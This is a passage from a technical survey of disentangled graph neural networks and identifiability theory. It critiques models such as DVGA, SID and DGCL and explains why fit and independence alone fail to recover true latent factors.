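This is zero when the three codes are independent. If z_g is empty and the other two are single Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ, it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.14 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.83 for ρ = 0.9.

The penalty is a problem when the real causes are correlated. Suppose remote computers tend to be busier, so that distance and processor use have a correlation of 0.9. The penalty would then be 0.83 for the correct codes, but zero for a model that stored both causes in z_g and left the other codes empty. *Context-Aware Interpretable Representations for Retrieval and Graph Convolutional Network Classification* (2026) makes a similar objection about images, where "ocean" and "blue" naturally occur together and forcing independence can distort the data's geometry.

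Even with independent causes, the objective only partly enforces the intended division. It favours storing a joint cause in z_g, because storing it in both z_f and z_e would add twice as much to the loss. But if z_g has room, a cause that affects only the nodes can be stored there or in z_f with the same loss, since the joint encoder receives the node attributes and the node decoder uses the joint code. The encoder for z_f doesn't receive the edges, but z_f can still contain edge information if the node attributes depend on the edges.

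### Channels inside the autoencoder

Two people may know each other through work and have nothing else in common. The dot product adds up all aspects of their vectors, so a mismatch in hobbies can cancel a strong match at work. In *Learning Network Representations with Disentangled Graph Auto-Encoder*, Fan and Gao (2024) aim for a decoder in which any one factor is enough to produce an edge. They propose a variational model, DVGA, and a simpler version, DGA, that computes each node's vector directly instead of sampling it.

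DVGA's encoder has K channels and reuses ADGCN's two sets of neighbour weights. DVGA then passes each channel through a normalising flow, a series of invertible steps that reshape the channel's distribution. Each step keeps some of the channel's numbers unchanged and uses them to rescale and shift the rest. The flow adds flexibility without combining numbers from different channels.

The factor-wise decoder measures how well two nodes match in each channel, takes the best match and adds the ordinary dot product:

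score(i,j) = max over k of cos(z(i,k), z(j,k)) + z(i)·z(j)

The sigmoid function turns this score into a probability. DGA's published encoder scales every channel to length 1, so the dot product equals the sum of the K cosines. The score therefore includes the best-matching channel's cosine twice and every other channel's cosine once.

The decoder falls short of the stated aim because it scores moderate similarity in every channel higher than a strong match in only one. Suppose there are four channels, and Anna and Ben match perfectly at work (cosine 1) but are opposites in the other three (cosine −1). Their score is 1 + (1 − 3) = −1, which gives an edge probability of 0.27. Two people with a similarity of 0.5 in every channel score 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92. Without the added dot product, one perfect match would give the highest possible score, regardless of similarity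 in the other channels.

Fan and Gao also add what they call an independence constraint. A classifier has to identify a channel from its initial projection of a node, before any routing. Training adjusts the projections and the classifier together to make this easy, much as FactorGCN does with its factor graphs. But channels that are easy to tell apart can still carry the same information. For example, two channels could both describe Anna's job, and the classifier could still identify them perfectly if the first number in the vector were always positive for one channel and negative for the other.

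The constraint also had little effect on link prediction. On Cora, removing it lowered DVGA's AUC from 97.1% to 97.0%, whereas removing the flow lowered it to 92.5% and using a single channel lowered it to 90.4%. Using a single channel had much less effect on DGA, lowering its AUC from 99.5% to 98.9%. The ordinary autoencoder scored 91.0%, so most of DGA's advantage over it on Cora cannot come from separating factors.

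*Variational Disentangled Graph Auto-Encoders for Link Prediction* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a closely related model that combines DisenGCN's routing with the plain dot-product decoder and penalises the mutual information between every two channels. Mutual information is zero only if two quantities are independent, so this penalty targets redundancy more directly than a channel classifier does. Like NED-VAE, the model still has difficulty with causes that are correlated in reality.

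*Disentangled Generative Graph Representation Learning* (2024) introduces DiGGR, a model that divides the graph into one subgraph per latent factor, hides some node features in each and reconstructs them from the rest. Reconstruction works well when a subgraph's edges join nodes whose features help to predict one another, whatever produced those edges.

### Factors as symmetries

The models so far treat factors as parts of a code that should be independent or recognisable. In *Symmetry-induced Disentanglement on Graphs*, Mercatali, Freitas and Garg (2022) instead build on a definition that Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2018 for data without a graph structure. Under this definition, a factor is something that one set of transformations changes and all the others leave unchanged.

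More exactly, let W be the set of possible states of the world. Let G be a group of transformations of these states, meaning that transformations can be combined and undone. Suppose that G splits into subgroups G₁ × … × Gₙ, one per factor. The function f takes a state w, produces the data and encodes it as a vector in Z. The representation is disentangled if two conditions hold:

- f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every transformation g and state w, so changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then changing the code.
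- Z splits into Z₁ × … × Zₙ, and only the transformations in Gᵢ affect Zᵢ.

For Anna, G₁ might strengthen or weaken her work ties, and G₂ might do the same for her family ties. In the rotated code from the first section, adding 1 to the strength of her work ties changes c₁ by 0.71 and c₂ by −0.71. G₁ changes both coordinates, so the code fails the second condition.

This definition does refer to the real causes, through the transformations of W. But a training set of separate, finished graphs does not show the same network before and after a transformation. In *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) argue that static observations are not enough for this kind of disentanglement and that an agent must interact with its environment to discover the symmetries.

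Mercatali and colleagues build their model, SID, from Lie groups, which are groups of continuous transformations such as rotation by any angle. A set of matrices A₁, …, A_k describes the basic directions of change, and the coordinates t₁, …, t_k specify how far to go in each. Together they give the transformation

g(t) = exp(t₁A₁ + … + t_kA_k),

where exp(M) = I + M + M²/2 + … is the matrix exponential. Each coordinate tᵢ should correspond to one factor. SID first encodes the graph as an ordinary embedding Z, then uses a separate GCN to compute each coordinate from Z. It learns the matrices Aᵢ, computes g(t) as a new embedding Ẑ, and rebuilds the graph from Ẑ.

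Two penalties taken from an image model in *Commutative Lie Group VAE for Disentanglement Learning* (2021) encourage the coordinates to act separately. The commutative penalty pushes AᵢAⱼ towards AⱼAᵢ. If they are equal for every pair, g(t) becomes a product of separate transformations exp(tᵢAᵢ), one for each coordinate. The Hessian penalty reduces the second derivatives ∂²g/∂tᵢ∂tⱼ, which measure how much the effect of one coordinate depends on another and are zero if AᵢAⱼ = 0.

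A two-coordinate example shows why the Hessian penalty is stricter. Let A₁ be the identity matrix and A₂ the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1. They commute, so the commutative penalty is zero. But g(t) is diagonal with entries exp(t₁ + t₂) and exp(t₁ − t₂), each of which depends on both coordinates, so the Hessian penalty is not zero. If A₁ and A₂ instead have diagonals (1, 0) and (0, 1), the entries are exp(t₁) and exp(t₂), and both penalties are zero. In tests on synthetic graphs, Mercatali and colleagues found that the Hessian penalty improved disentanglement scores more than the commutative one.

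Both penalties apply only to the step from t to Ẑ. The encoder that computes t and the decoder that turns Ẑ into a graph can still mix the factors. For example, if t₁ is the sum of work and family ties and t₂ is their difference, the matrices with diagonals (1, 0) and (0, 1) still incur no penalty. Mercatali and colleagues say they have not considered or proved identifiability.

They also doubt that every latent space can split completely, because graphs often summarise complex interactions. In a family firm, for example, hiring a cousin changes work ties in a way that depends on family ties. Their conditional version therefore adds a second set of states, E, that need not be disentangled, and requires

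f(g·w, e) = g·f(w, e) for every g, w and e.

The transformations only have to behave properly while e stays fixed. In practice, the model averages g(t) with the original embedding Z and applies ReLU before rebuilding the graph. This is reasonable for real graphs, but it makes the coordinates less meaningful, because Z is an ordinary embedding of the whole graph and can also carry information about the factors. When Mercatali and colleagues plotted correlations between the learned features, the conditional version had correlated regions outside the expected blocks. They suggest that Z may be the cause.

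### Recognising altered copies

Contrastive learning compares graphs instead of reconstructing them. It alters each graph slightly and trains the encoder to give the original and its altered copy similar vectors, and to give different graphs dissimilar ones. *Disentangled Contrastive Learning on Graphs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies this separately to each of K channels. Its network, DGCL, begins with ordinary message-passing layers that all channels share. Each channel k then applies its own message-passing layer and summarises the whole graph i in a vector z(i,k).

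Channel k has to pick out the altered copy of graph i from the altered copies of all N graphs:

p(i | k) = exp(cos(z(i,k), z′(i,k))/τ) / Σ exp(cos(z(i,k), z′(j,k))/τ), summed over the graphs j

Here z′ is the vector of an altered copy and τ is a temperature. DGCL also learns a prototype vector for each channel. The closer z(i,k) is to its channel's prototype, the larger the channel's weight w(i,k) for graph i, and each graph's weights add up to 1. The overall probability of recognising the copy is Σₖ w(i,k) p(i | k).

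Suppose two channels have equal weights and identify the copy with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. The overall probability is then 0.6. Training uses a lower bound on the logarithm of this probability, which requires recalculating each channel's responsibility. The first channel's responsibility is (0.5 × 0.9)/0.6 = 0.75 and the second's is 0.25, so the better channel has more influence on the next update.

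Li and colleagues argue that dividing the task this way enforces independence without an extra penalty and encourages channels that match the true factors. The objective gives little support for this, because it doesn't favour different channels over identical ones of the same quality. If each of the K channels recognises the copy with probability 0.9, the overall probability is 0.9 in both cases.

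A channel that records only one factor can do worse than a channel that records everything about the graph. Suppose the factor has eight equally common values. In a batch of 128 graphs, about 16 share any given value, so the single-factor channel can pick out the right copy with a probability of only about 1/16, while the other channel can get close to 1. Several single-factor channels might identify the graph if their information were combined, but the formula averages their separate probabilities.

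The result also depends on how the method alters the graphs. DGCL uses four alterations from *Graph Contrastive Learning with Augmentations* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2020): dropping nodes, adding or dropping edges, hiding node attributes, and keeping only a sampled subgraph. Using any of them means assuming that it leaves the graph's meaning intact. Training rewards a channel for giving both copies the same vector, so it discourages the channel from recording anything that the alteration changes.

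That assumption fails for some graphs. You et al. found that changing edges improved classification of social networks but harmed it for NCI1, a dataset of molecules, no matter how many edges they changed. An edge in NCI1 is a covalent bond, and adding or removing one can produce a different or impossible compound. *Why Does Dropping Edges Usually Outperform Adding Edges in Graph Contrastive Learning?* (2024) notes that the effect of changing an edge is unknown without labels.

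In DGCL's synthetic graphs, the planted factor is the probability that two members of a community share an edge, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Dropping 20% of the edges, the default in You and colleagues' method, turns a community with a density of 0.5 into one with a density of 0.4. The two graphs have different values of the planted factor, but training treats them as equivalent.

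A well-chosen alteration can help separate what changes from what stays the same. *Boundary Embedding Shaping with Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Graph Structural Disentanglement* (2026) explicitly assumes that one group of latent variables stays fixed across graphs of the same class and determines the label, while another varies sufficiently. But this division doesn't separate the causes within either group. If an alteration doesn't change work or family ties, agreement between the copies gives no reason to put the two kinds of tie in different channels.

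### What the objectives reward

| Model | Main task | Pressure on the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Variational graph autoencoder | Rebuild the edges | A prior with independent coordinates |
| NED-VAE | Rebuild node and edge attributes | Independence within and between codes |
| DVGA and DGA | Rebuild the edges | Channels that a classifier can tell apart |
| SID | Rebuild node features and edges | Transformations that act separately |
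| DGCL | Match altered copies | A separate matching task for each channel |

Anna's contacts can again be split by work and family, which produced the ties, or by distance. Reconstruction favours whichever split predicts the edges better, and where people live may predict them very well. An independence penalty favours the split whose parts vary more independently across the population. If people often hire their relatives, work and family ties overlap, and the penalty could favour distance instead. SID's matrices can satisfy both penalties under either split. Training altered copies of a graph to agree favours whatever survives the alterations and distinguishes one graph from another, which may be distance as easily as work.

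None of these objectives contains a term for matching the true generative factors. Such a term would require labels for those factors on at least some graphs, and these methods are meant for graphs without such labels.

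## Why good fit and independence do not single out the true factors

A model can reproduce its data perfectly with exactly independent latent factors and still have the wrong factors, because other sets of independent factors can fit the data equally well. Better training or more data of the same kind can't remove this ambiguity. Removing it requires a further assumption that is true of the data.

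### Rotated Gaussian factors

The basic case is the rotated code from the first section, which turns two independent standard Gaussian factors, Anna's work ties (z₁) and family ties (z₂), by 45 degrees into c₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and c₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. All four variables have variance 1, so c₁ has a correlation of 1/√2, about 0.71, with each true factor, and c₂ has correlations of about −0.71 with z₁ and 0.71 with z₂. Each new variable is therefore equally close to both true factors.

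The joint density of the true factors explains why the data can't reveal the mixing:

p(z₁, z₂) = exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2) / 2π

The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes by 10 degrees, 80 degrees, or any other angle produces another pair of independent standard Gaussians. A model that uses any of these pairs can fit the data equally well by rotating that pair back before it generates an observation.

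Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, also explain the problem by counting. Means and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution. Ten observed variables have 55 distinct variances and covariances, but the matrix that mixes ten factors into them has 100 unknown entries. More data would make the estimates of those 55 numbers more precise but would not add any new ones. In their simplest example, a computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reporting heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so μ = σ = 1 and μ = σ = 2 both give 84%, and no number of tosses can tell them apart.

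With other distributions, rotating independent factors generally makes them dependent. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Then c₁ can reach its maximum of 1.41 only if both factors equal 1, which forces c₂ to be 0. When c₁ is 0, c₂ can lie anywhere between −1.41 and 1.41. The rotated variables now depend on each other, so a test for independence can detect the rotation. More generally, two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian, as *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) notes.

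Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact to recover factors from linear mixtures, up to order, sign and scale, provided that at most one factor is Gaussian. Many deep generative models lose this advantage. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that VAEs usually assume Gaussian factors, which brings back the rotation problem.

### The same rotation in a graph

The inner-product decoder of the variational graph autoencoder has the same weakness, because rotating all the node vectors together leaves every dot product, and so every edge probability, unchanged. In the previous section's example, a 45-degree rotation moves Anna from (2, 0) to (1.41, −1.41) and Ben from (1.5, 0.5) to (1.41, −0.71), but their dot product is still 3. Anna's vector now has two non-zero coordinates of equal size instead of a single one, but her predicted contacts are the same.

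The rotation also leaves the prior unchanged, because a rotated standard Gaussian is still a standard Gaussian. The model therefore gives every possible graph the same probability before and after the rotation, so more nodes or more graphs would not help identify the true axes.

Adding node features doesn't help if a learned decoder reconstructs them from z(i), since the decoder's first matrix can undo a rotation of z(i). Labels are similarly limited. If a final layer multiplies a vector by a set of weights, rotating both leaves the score unchanged, so good classification alone can't determine the axes.

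### Independence is too weak for nonlinear mixtures

Linear ICA can identify the true factors by assuming they are non-Gaussian, but the process that turns hidden causes into a graph is rarely linear, and neural networks are nonlinear too. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions with independent components. Their work generalises a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s.

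The construction can start from any mixture. Suppose that work ties z₁ and family ties z₂ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first new variable is their sum, s = z₁ + z₂. The second, r, is a person's rank in family ties among people with the same sum, as a fraction from 0 to 1. Anna has z = (0.3, 0.2), so her sum is 0.5. Among people with that sum, family ties range from 0 to 0.5, so her rank is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Someone with z = (0.8, 0.7) has a sum of 1.5. Among people with that sum, family ties range from 0.5 to 1, so the rank is (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5, which is also 0.4.

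Within every group the ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the rank is independent of the sum. Together the two variables keep all the information, since a sum of 0.5 and a rank of 0.4 can only come from (0.3, 0.2). Replacing the sum with its own rank in the whole population, which is 0.125 for Anna, makes it evenly spread too. The new pair then has exactly the same distribution as the true factors, although its first member is a blend of work and family. The same procedure would work with z₁ + 3z₂ or z₁z₂ in place of the sum.

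### Locatello's theorem

In this construction one of the new variables can still be nearly pure. Locatello and colleagues proved a version in which every new variable depends on every true factor. Their Theorem 1 applies to two or more independent factors with a density. It establishes that infinitely many invertible functions f map the factors' possible values to themselves in such a way that f(z) has the same distribution as z and, almost everywhere,

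∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j.

A small change in any one true factor therefore changes all the new ones, which is the opposite of disentanglement.

The proof reduces every case to the Gaussian rotation. It first converts each factor to its percentile, then converts the percentile to the matching value of a standard Gaussian. Next it multiplies the resulting vector by a rotation or reflection matrix with no zero entries. Finally it reverses the two conversions, so that each new variable has the distribution of an original factor. Only the matrix step mixes anything. Here are two people who differ only in family ties, with factors again spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a 45-degree turn:

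| Step | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| True factors (work, family) | (0.90, 0.50) | (0.90, 0.90) |
| Gaussian values | (1.28, 0.00) | (1.28, 1.28) |
| After the turn | (0.91, −0.91) | (1.81, 0.00) |
| Converted back | (0.82, 0.18) | (0.97, 0.50) |

The two people have identical work ties, but both of their new variables differ.

Suppose a process g produces the data from the true factors, x = g(z). A second process that starts from the mixed factors f(z), undoes f and then applies g would produce the same observations with the same frequencies. An unsupervised method receives only x, so it must return the same representation whichever process is real. That representation can't be disentangled with respect to both z and f(z).

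The theorem requires more than one factor, since a single factor has nothing to mix with. It also requires the factors to have a density, which excludes yes-or-no factors, such as whether two people are related. These can behave differently. If two independent yes-or-no factors each have probability ½, then "exactly one of them is true" is independent of either factor, and the ambiguity returns. But if their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, the four combinations have probabilities 0.12, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.42, and apart from harmless relabellings, only the original pair of independent factors produces these four numbers. This assumes that the four combinations are visible in the data, which a graph with one kind of edge does not guarantee. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for factors that are not independent, but their theorem doesn't cover that case.

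The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible generative process, but it doesn't imply that disentanglement always fails in practice. Locatello and colleagues state that real processes may have structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit. They ask for biases both in the model, so that it favors a particular set of solutions, and in the data, so that those solutions match the true process. The theorem also doesn't predict how often a given network will find the right factors, which they examined separately by training more than 12,000 models.

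### Conditional independence over time

Requiring the factors to be independent at each moment given the past can also fail to recover them, even though data collected over time contain more information than a single snapshot. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example.

A two-factor version is easy to check. Suppose that Anna's ties this week depend on last week's ties, marked with a prime, and on a work event of size a:

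z₁ = 0.6z₁′ + 0.3z₂′ + a + noise

z₂ = 0.3z₁′ + 0.6z₂′ + noise

The two noise terms are independent Gaussians with the same variance, so the factors are independent given the past. In the rotated variables the same process becomes

c₁ = 0.9c₁′ + 0.71a + noise

c₂ = 0.3c₂′ − 0.71a + noise

The new noise terms are again independent Gaussians with the same variance. Both descriptions therefore satisfy conditional independence, and both generate the same data once the decoder undoes the rotation. But the causes differ. In the first description, work and family ties influence each other and the event affects only work, while in the second, the two factors never influence each other and the event affects both.

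Lachapelle and colleagues construct such a pair for any symmetric matrix of influences, with any number of factors. The ambiguity remains even though the learner observes the event a, so observing an extra quantity isn't necessarily enough either.

### Which relation produced which edge

A disentangled GNN that sorts edges faces a discrete form of the problem. Suppose Anna has five contacts and each tie arose from either work or family. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the relations to the edges. If the names of the two groups don't matter, two assignments that differ only in which group has which name count as one, which leaves 16. All 16 produce the same five edges. With the forty contacts and three kinds of tie from the first section, there are 3⁴⁰ assignments, about 12 billion billion.

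Choosing among the candidate factors requires something beyond the list of edges. The wider pattern of edges could help, but only with an assumption about how each relation forms. For example, if relatives nearly always know one another, then a contact of Anna's who knows none of her relatives probably isn't a relative. Confirming such a rule from the graph requires already knowing which edges join relatives.

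Most methods rely on node features and assume that similar nodes link. Suppose that three of Anna's contacts share her employer, a fourth shares her surname, and the fifth is a cousin at the same firm. Assigning each edge to the aspect in which the two people are alike settles four edges but leaves the cousin's ambiguous, so 2 of the 32 possible assignments remain. If the profiles list only age and town, the same rule will sort the contacts by age and town, and the result may have nothing to do with work and family. Ma and colleagues accept that their similarity hypothesis is useful only if the features contain enough information about the relevant factor.

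The DisenGCN paper supports the assumption with evidence from sociology and linguistics that similarity helps explain why links exist. That evidence bears on whether two people are likely to be connected, but it is weaker support for deciding which similarity connected them, because colleagues often live in the same town and have similar incomes. For graphs without features, DisenGCN uses lists of contacts instead, so it has to infer the factor behind each edge from the edges themselves. Two people then look alike if they know the same people. This can find social circles, but in a family firm the colleagues and the relatives form a single circle.

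Some datasets record the relation behind each edge, so it doesn't have to be inferred. In a multiplex graph, the same nodes have several layers of edges, such as one for work and one for family. The harder task is then to separate what the layers share from what is specific to each. *Causality-Driven Disentangled Representation Learning in Multiplex Graphs* (2026) proves that, at the optimum of its objective, the shared part of the representation carries no layer-specific information. To conclude that the layer-specific part carries only layer-specific information, it has to assume that this part is approximately minimal, meaning that it keeps little beyond what is needed to identify the layer.

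### Separating a cause from its companion

Finding the one part of a graph that determines its label is easier than recovering every factor, because the learner has labels and only has to divide each graph into two pieces. For example, a molecule may contain a group of atoms that makes it toxic and a scaffold that happens to be common among the toxic molecules in a dataset. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, proved that even finding this part is impossible without further assumptions if the data come from several unlabelled environments.

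In their simplest model, each graph has one of two labels and consists of two pieces. The first piece is either a house or a cycle, and the second is either a grid or a hexagon. Each label has a matching shape in both pairs. The first piece, which stands for the cause, fails to match the label with probability α, which is the same in every environment. The second fails to match with probability β, which varies between environments, so its connection to the label is unreliable.

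Suppose two environments of equal size have (α, β) = (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3). Someone who knows which environment each graph came from can solve the task easily, because the first piece mismatches 20% of the time in both environments, while the second mismatches 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. Once the environments are mixed, each piece mismatches 20% of the time. In 1,000 mixed graphs, we expect both pieces to match in 640, only the first in 160, only the second in 160, and neither in 40.

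The mixed data would have the same distribution if the pieces swapped roles, with the grid or hexagon as the stable piece and the house or cycle as the unreliable one. Any algorithm would therefore receive the same input in both cases and give the same answer, which would be wrong in one of them. This holds for any network architecture and any amount of data.

Some methods try to make up for missing environments by generating new ones. They estimate which piece of a graph is the cause, then combine that piece and its label with the non-causal piece of another graph. This backfires if they mistake the non-causal piece for the cause. Chen and colleagues start with environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2) and show that this mistake produces a new environment of (0.5, 0.15). There, the true cause matches the label only half the time, no better than chance, while the non-causal piece matches it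 85% of the time. Other methods try to infer which environment each graph came from, but two of these, MoleOOD and GIL, did worse than ordinary training in the paper's experiments.

Chen and colleagues add two assumptions. *Variation sufficiency* requires that, for every misleading piece, at least two training environments differ in how it relates to the label, while the cause's relation stays the same. Without this, even knowing the environments wouldn't help. *Variation consistency* concerns which piece has the stronger connection to the label. The published condition only requires the two strengths to differ in each environment, and the example above meets it, since 20% differs from both 10% and 30%. The accompanying explanation is stricter and rules the example out, because it requires the same piece to be stronger in every environment. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic for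 molecules, because how people collect data can hardly change whether a functional group or a scaffold has the stronger connection.

Even the stricter reading leaves some cases ambiguous. Mixing (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.15) gives mismatch rates of 20% and 12.5%. The same mixture arises if the second piece is the cause, with a constant rate of 12.5%, and the first is its companion, with rates of 15% and 25%. Both versions satisfy both assumptions. Telling them apart requires extra information, which GALA, the method Chen and colleagues propose, gets from an assistant model. GALA separates the graphs that the assistant classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, then looks for the piece that graphs with the same label share across the two groups. The assistant must be sensitive to shifts between environments, so that its mistakes depend on the misleading piece. GALA improved results by up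 to 30% on some datasets, which suggests that assistants often meet this condition in practice. If the assistant relied on the true cause instead, GALA would select the misleading piece.

### What an inductive bias can settle

Disentangled GNNs have channels, penalties and routing rules that make some solutions easier to reach than others, so their designers can reply that these networks are not arbitrary generative models. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing can favor one set of factors over another that is equally independent and fits equally well, and one can check what each bias does.

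Separate channels do break the rotational symmetry. The decoder of Fan and Gao's DGA adds the cosine of the best-matching channel to the ordinary dot product. Suppose Anna's two channels are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and Ben's are (1, 0) and (0, −1). They match perfectly in the first channel and are opposites in the second, so the best cosine is 1, the dot product is 0, and the edge probability is 0.73. If a 45-degree turn mixes the two channels, the dot product stays 0 but both cosines become 0, and the probability drops to 0.50. One division into channels can therefore fit the data better than another, but the best-fitting division is the one in which a strong match in a single channel best explains the edges. If people tend to connect when they have a moderate amount in common in several respects, the best-fitting channels may not correspond to any of those respects.

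Sparsity can also distinguish the true factors from rotated versions that fit equally well. If most people have strong ties of only one kind, their true vectors lie close to the axes, and a rotation moves them away. Varimax, an old method from psychology, rotates the vectors to concentrate the large values in few coordinates. *Co-factor analysis of citation networks* (2024) applies it to papers and their citations, and reports conditions under which it recovers the factors up to sign and order. Roughly, the factors must be independent, more skewed than a Gaussian, and neither too sparse nor too heavy-tailed. *On varimax asymptotics in network models and spectral methods for dimensionality reduction* (Cape, 2024) derives the limiting distribution of such rotated node vectors for certain random graph models. So a graph can contain enough information to determine the axes if its factors have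 a suitable distribution. If the factors are Gaussian, varimax still returns axes, but they are meaningless.

It also matters which links are assumed to be sparse. In the weekly example, the true description has five links, four between this week's and last week's factors and one from the event to work. The rotated description has only four, because each factor depends only on its own past and the event. Minimizing the total number of links would therefore select the wrong factors, while minimizing the number of factors the event affects would select the right ones.

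A more general proposal restricts how the factors affect the data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* requires different factors to change the observation in perpendicular directions. With some further conditions, this makes the factors recoverable, though if they are independent, at most one may be Gaussian. The paper's example is the position of a ball on a field, described either by coordinates x and y or by a distance and an angle. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere, the independence criterion selects x and y. Without independence, the paper's approach still selects x and y, because every combination of their values can occur.

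This doesn't contradict Locatello's theorem, which allows any generative process, because it adds a condition that may not hold. The condition fails, for example, if work affects Anna's ties to Ben and Carla while a hobby affects her ties to Carla and Dev. The two changes are then (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which aren't perpendicular because their dot product is 1. The theory also assumes a smooth, invertible map from factors to observations, whereas an edge is usually either present or absent. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) adds that without assumptions about the factors' distribution, even maps that preserve all small distances fix the factors only up to affine transformations, which include rotations.

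A model may also contain a bias that nobody chose for this purpose. The standard VAE encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate, mainly for convenience. Suppose the decoder needs a noise level of 0.1 in one direction but works with a noise level of 1 in the perpendicular direction. If the coordinates line up with these directions, the noise adds about 1.8 to the penalty against the prior. If they are turned by 45 degrees, both coordinates need a noise level of 0.1, and this contribution doubles to 3.6. Training therefore favors the aligned coordinates, even though the prior and the likelihood are the same for both arrangements. The variational graph autoencoder has the same kind of encoder, so it may also settle on particular axes. Those axes depend on the precision the decoder needs in each direction, so they match work and family only if the two factors differ in this precision.

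*Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) argues that VAEs do well on two standard sets of rendered images because the true factors happen to line up with the directions that the encoder favours. To test this, the researchers slightly altered each image, changing the local pattern of variation but not the generative factors. The leading VAE methods then failed to disentangle the factors, even with the same architectures and objectives. Their earlier success had therefore depended on a feature of the images that the alteration removed. A method that used the order of observations in time did equally well on the original and altered images.

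## Assumptions that make the factors recoverable

Some theorems prove that the true factors can be recovered. Each relies on extra information that the mixed alternatives in the previous section cannot reproduce, such as another measurement or an experiment on one of the hidden causes. How useful these theorems are for disentangled GNNs depends on how often real graphs come with such information.

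### Auxiliary variables

An auxiliary variable is an extra observed quantity that shifts the distribution of the factors. Suppose work and family ties are independent Gaussians in two towns. In the first town, both have variance 1. In the second, one large employer dominates, so work ties have variance 4 and family ties still have variance 1. The code rotated by 45 degrees fits the first town as well as the true factors do, because c₁ and c₂ are also independent there. In the second town, c₁ and c₂ have a correlation of −0.6. Requiring the factors to be independent within each town can therefore rule out the rotation, and the only extra data this takes is a record of where each person lives.

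The two factors' variances have to change differently between towns. If both variances were 4 in the second town, the rotated factors would be independent in both towns, and knowing which town each observation came from would not help recover the true factors. Recovering factors from a nonlinear mixture also takes more variation between towns than this linear example does.

### Link weights as the extra measurement

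In a graph, the weight of a link can play this part. Sasaki (2024), in *Identifiability of a statistical model with two latent vectors*, gives each node a hidden vector s of d factors. One function f, the same for all nodes, turns it into the node's features, x = f(s). The function must be smooth and invertible, so the features have to contain full information about every factor. For each pair of nodes, the model then draws a link weight w between 0 and K:

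log p(w | s, s′) = Σ qᵢ(w, sᵢ, s′ᵢ) − log Z(s, s′), summed over the d factors i

Here s and s′ are the vectors of the two nodes, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each function qᵢ compares two people on a single factor, so it can compare Anna's work ties with Ben's work ties but not with his family ties.

Sasaki's general theorems cover two hidden vectors of any size, subject to conditions on dimension. In the least restrictive model, twice the dimension of the first vector must be at most the dimension of the second plus that of the auxiliary variable. In a graph, both vectors have dimension d and the auxiliary variable is the link weight, a single number, so the condition becomes 2d ≤ d + 1, which allows only one factor. The result for graphs therefore uses the factor-by-factor form above, which requires K to be at least d and the weights to respond to the factors in sufficiently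 different ways.

Under these conditions, the data determine the factors up to their order and an invertible function of each one. If the mixed derivative of qᵢ with respect to sᵢ and s′ᵢ also doesn't depend on sᵢ, as when qᵢ contains the product sᵢs′ᵢ, only the factors' order, scales and zero points remain undetermined. Neither result assumes anything about the distribution of the factors across people, so the factors can be Gaussian and can be correlated. Allowing correlation matters for causes such as work and family, which tend to vary together.

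### Why the largest weight matters

Suppose that a second set of factors, c, explains the same data. Comparing the log-probability of weight w with that of weight 0 cancels Z. Now change Anna's factor l and Ben's factor m slightly at the same time and measure the joint effect on this comparison. The effect is zero unless l = m, so the results form a diagonal matrix D(w). The same must hold for c, which gives

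D(w) = Jᵀ D̃(w) J′,

where D̃(w) is the diagonal matrix for c, and J and J′ contain the derivatives of c with respect to s for Anna and for Ben. A single equation of this kind leaves J free to mix the factors. With d equations whose diagonals are linearly independent, J can have only one non-zero entry in each row, so each new factor depends on just one true factor. There are K + 1 possible weights and so K comparisons with weight 0. That is where the condition K ≥ d comes from.

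A plain yes-or-no edge has K = 1, so the theorem covers only one factor. For the dot-product decoder of the variational graph autoencoder, the single matrix D is the identity, so every rotation satisfies the equation, and the factors really are ambiguous when the condition fails.

A third level of tie strength can remove the rotation ambiguity. Suppose ties are absent, weak or strong, and the score for a weak tie is 2s₁s′₁ + s₂s′₂. Multiplying the first factor by √2 turns this score into an ordinary dot product, which any rotation leaves unchanged. If the score for a strong tie is s₁s′₁ + 2s₂s′₂, the same rescaling turns it into half the first product plus twice the second. After a 45-degree rotation, the strong-tie score would include the product of Anna's first factor and Ben's second, which the model forbids.

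More levels don't help if they all carry the same kind of information. Suppose the weight is the number of messages two people exchange, and it follows a Poisson distribution with mean exp(s·s′). The score for w messages is then w times the dot product, so all the diagonals are multiples of one another, and rotation remains possible even if some pairs exchange thousands of messages. The weights can be unordered labels, since the proof doesn't depend on their order.

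| What the graph records | K | Factors the theorem can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Edge or no edge | 1 | 1 |
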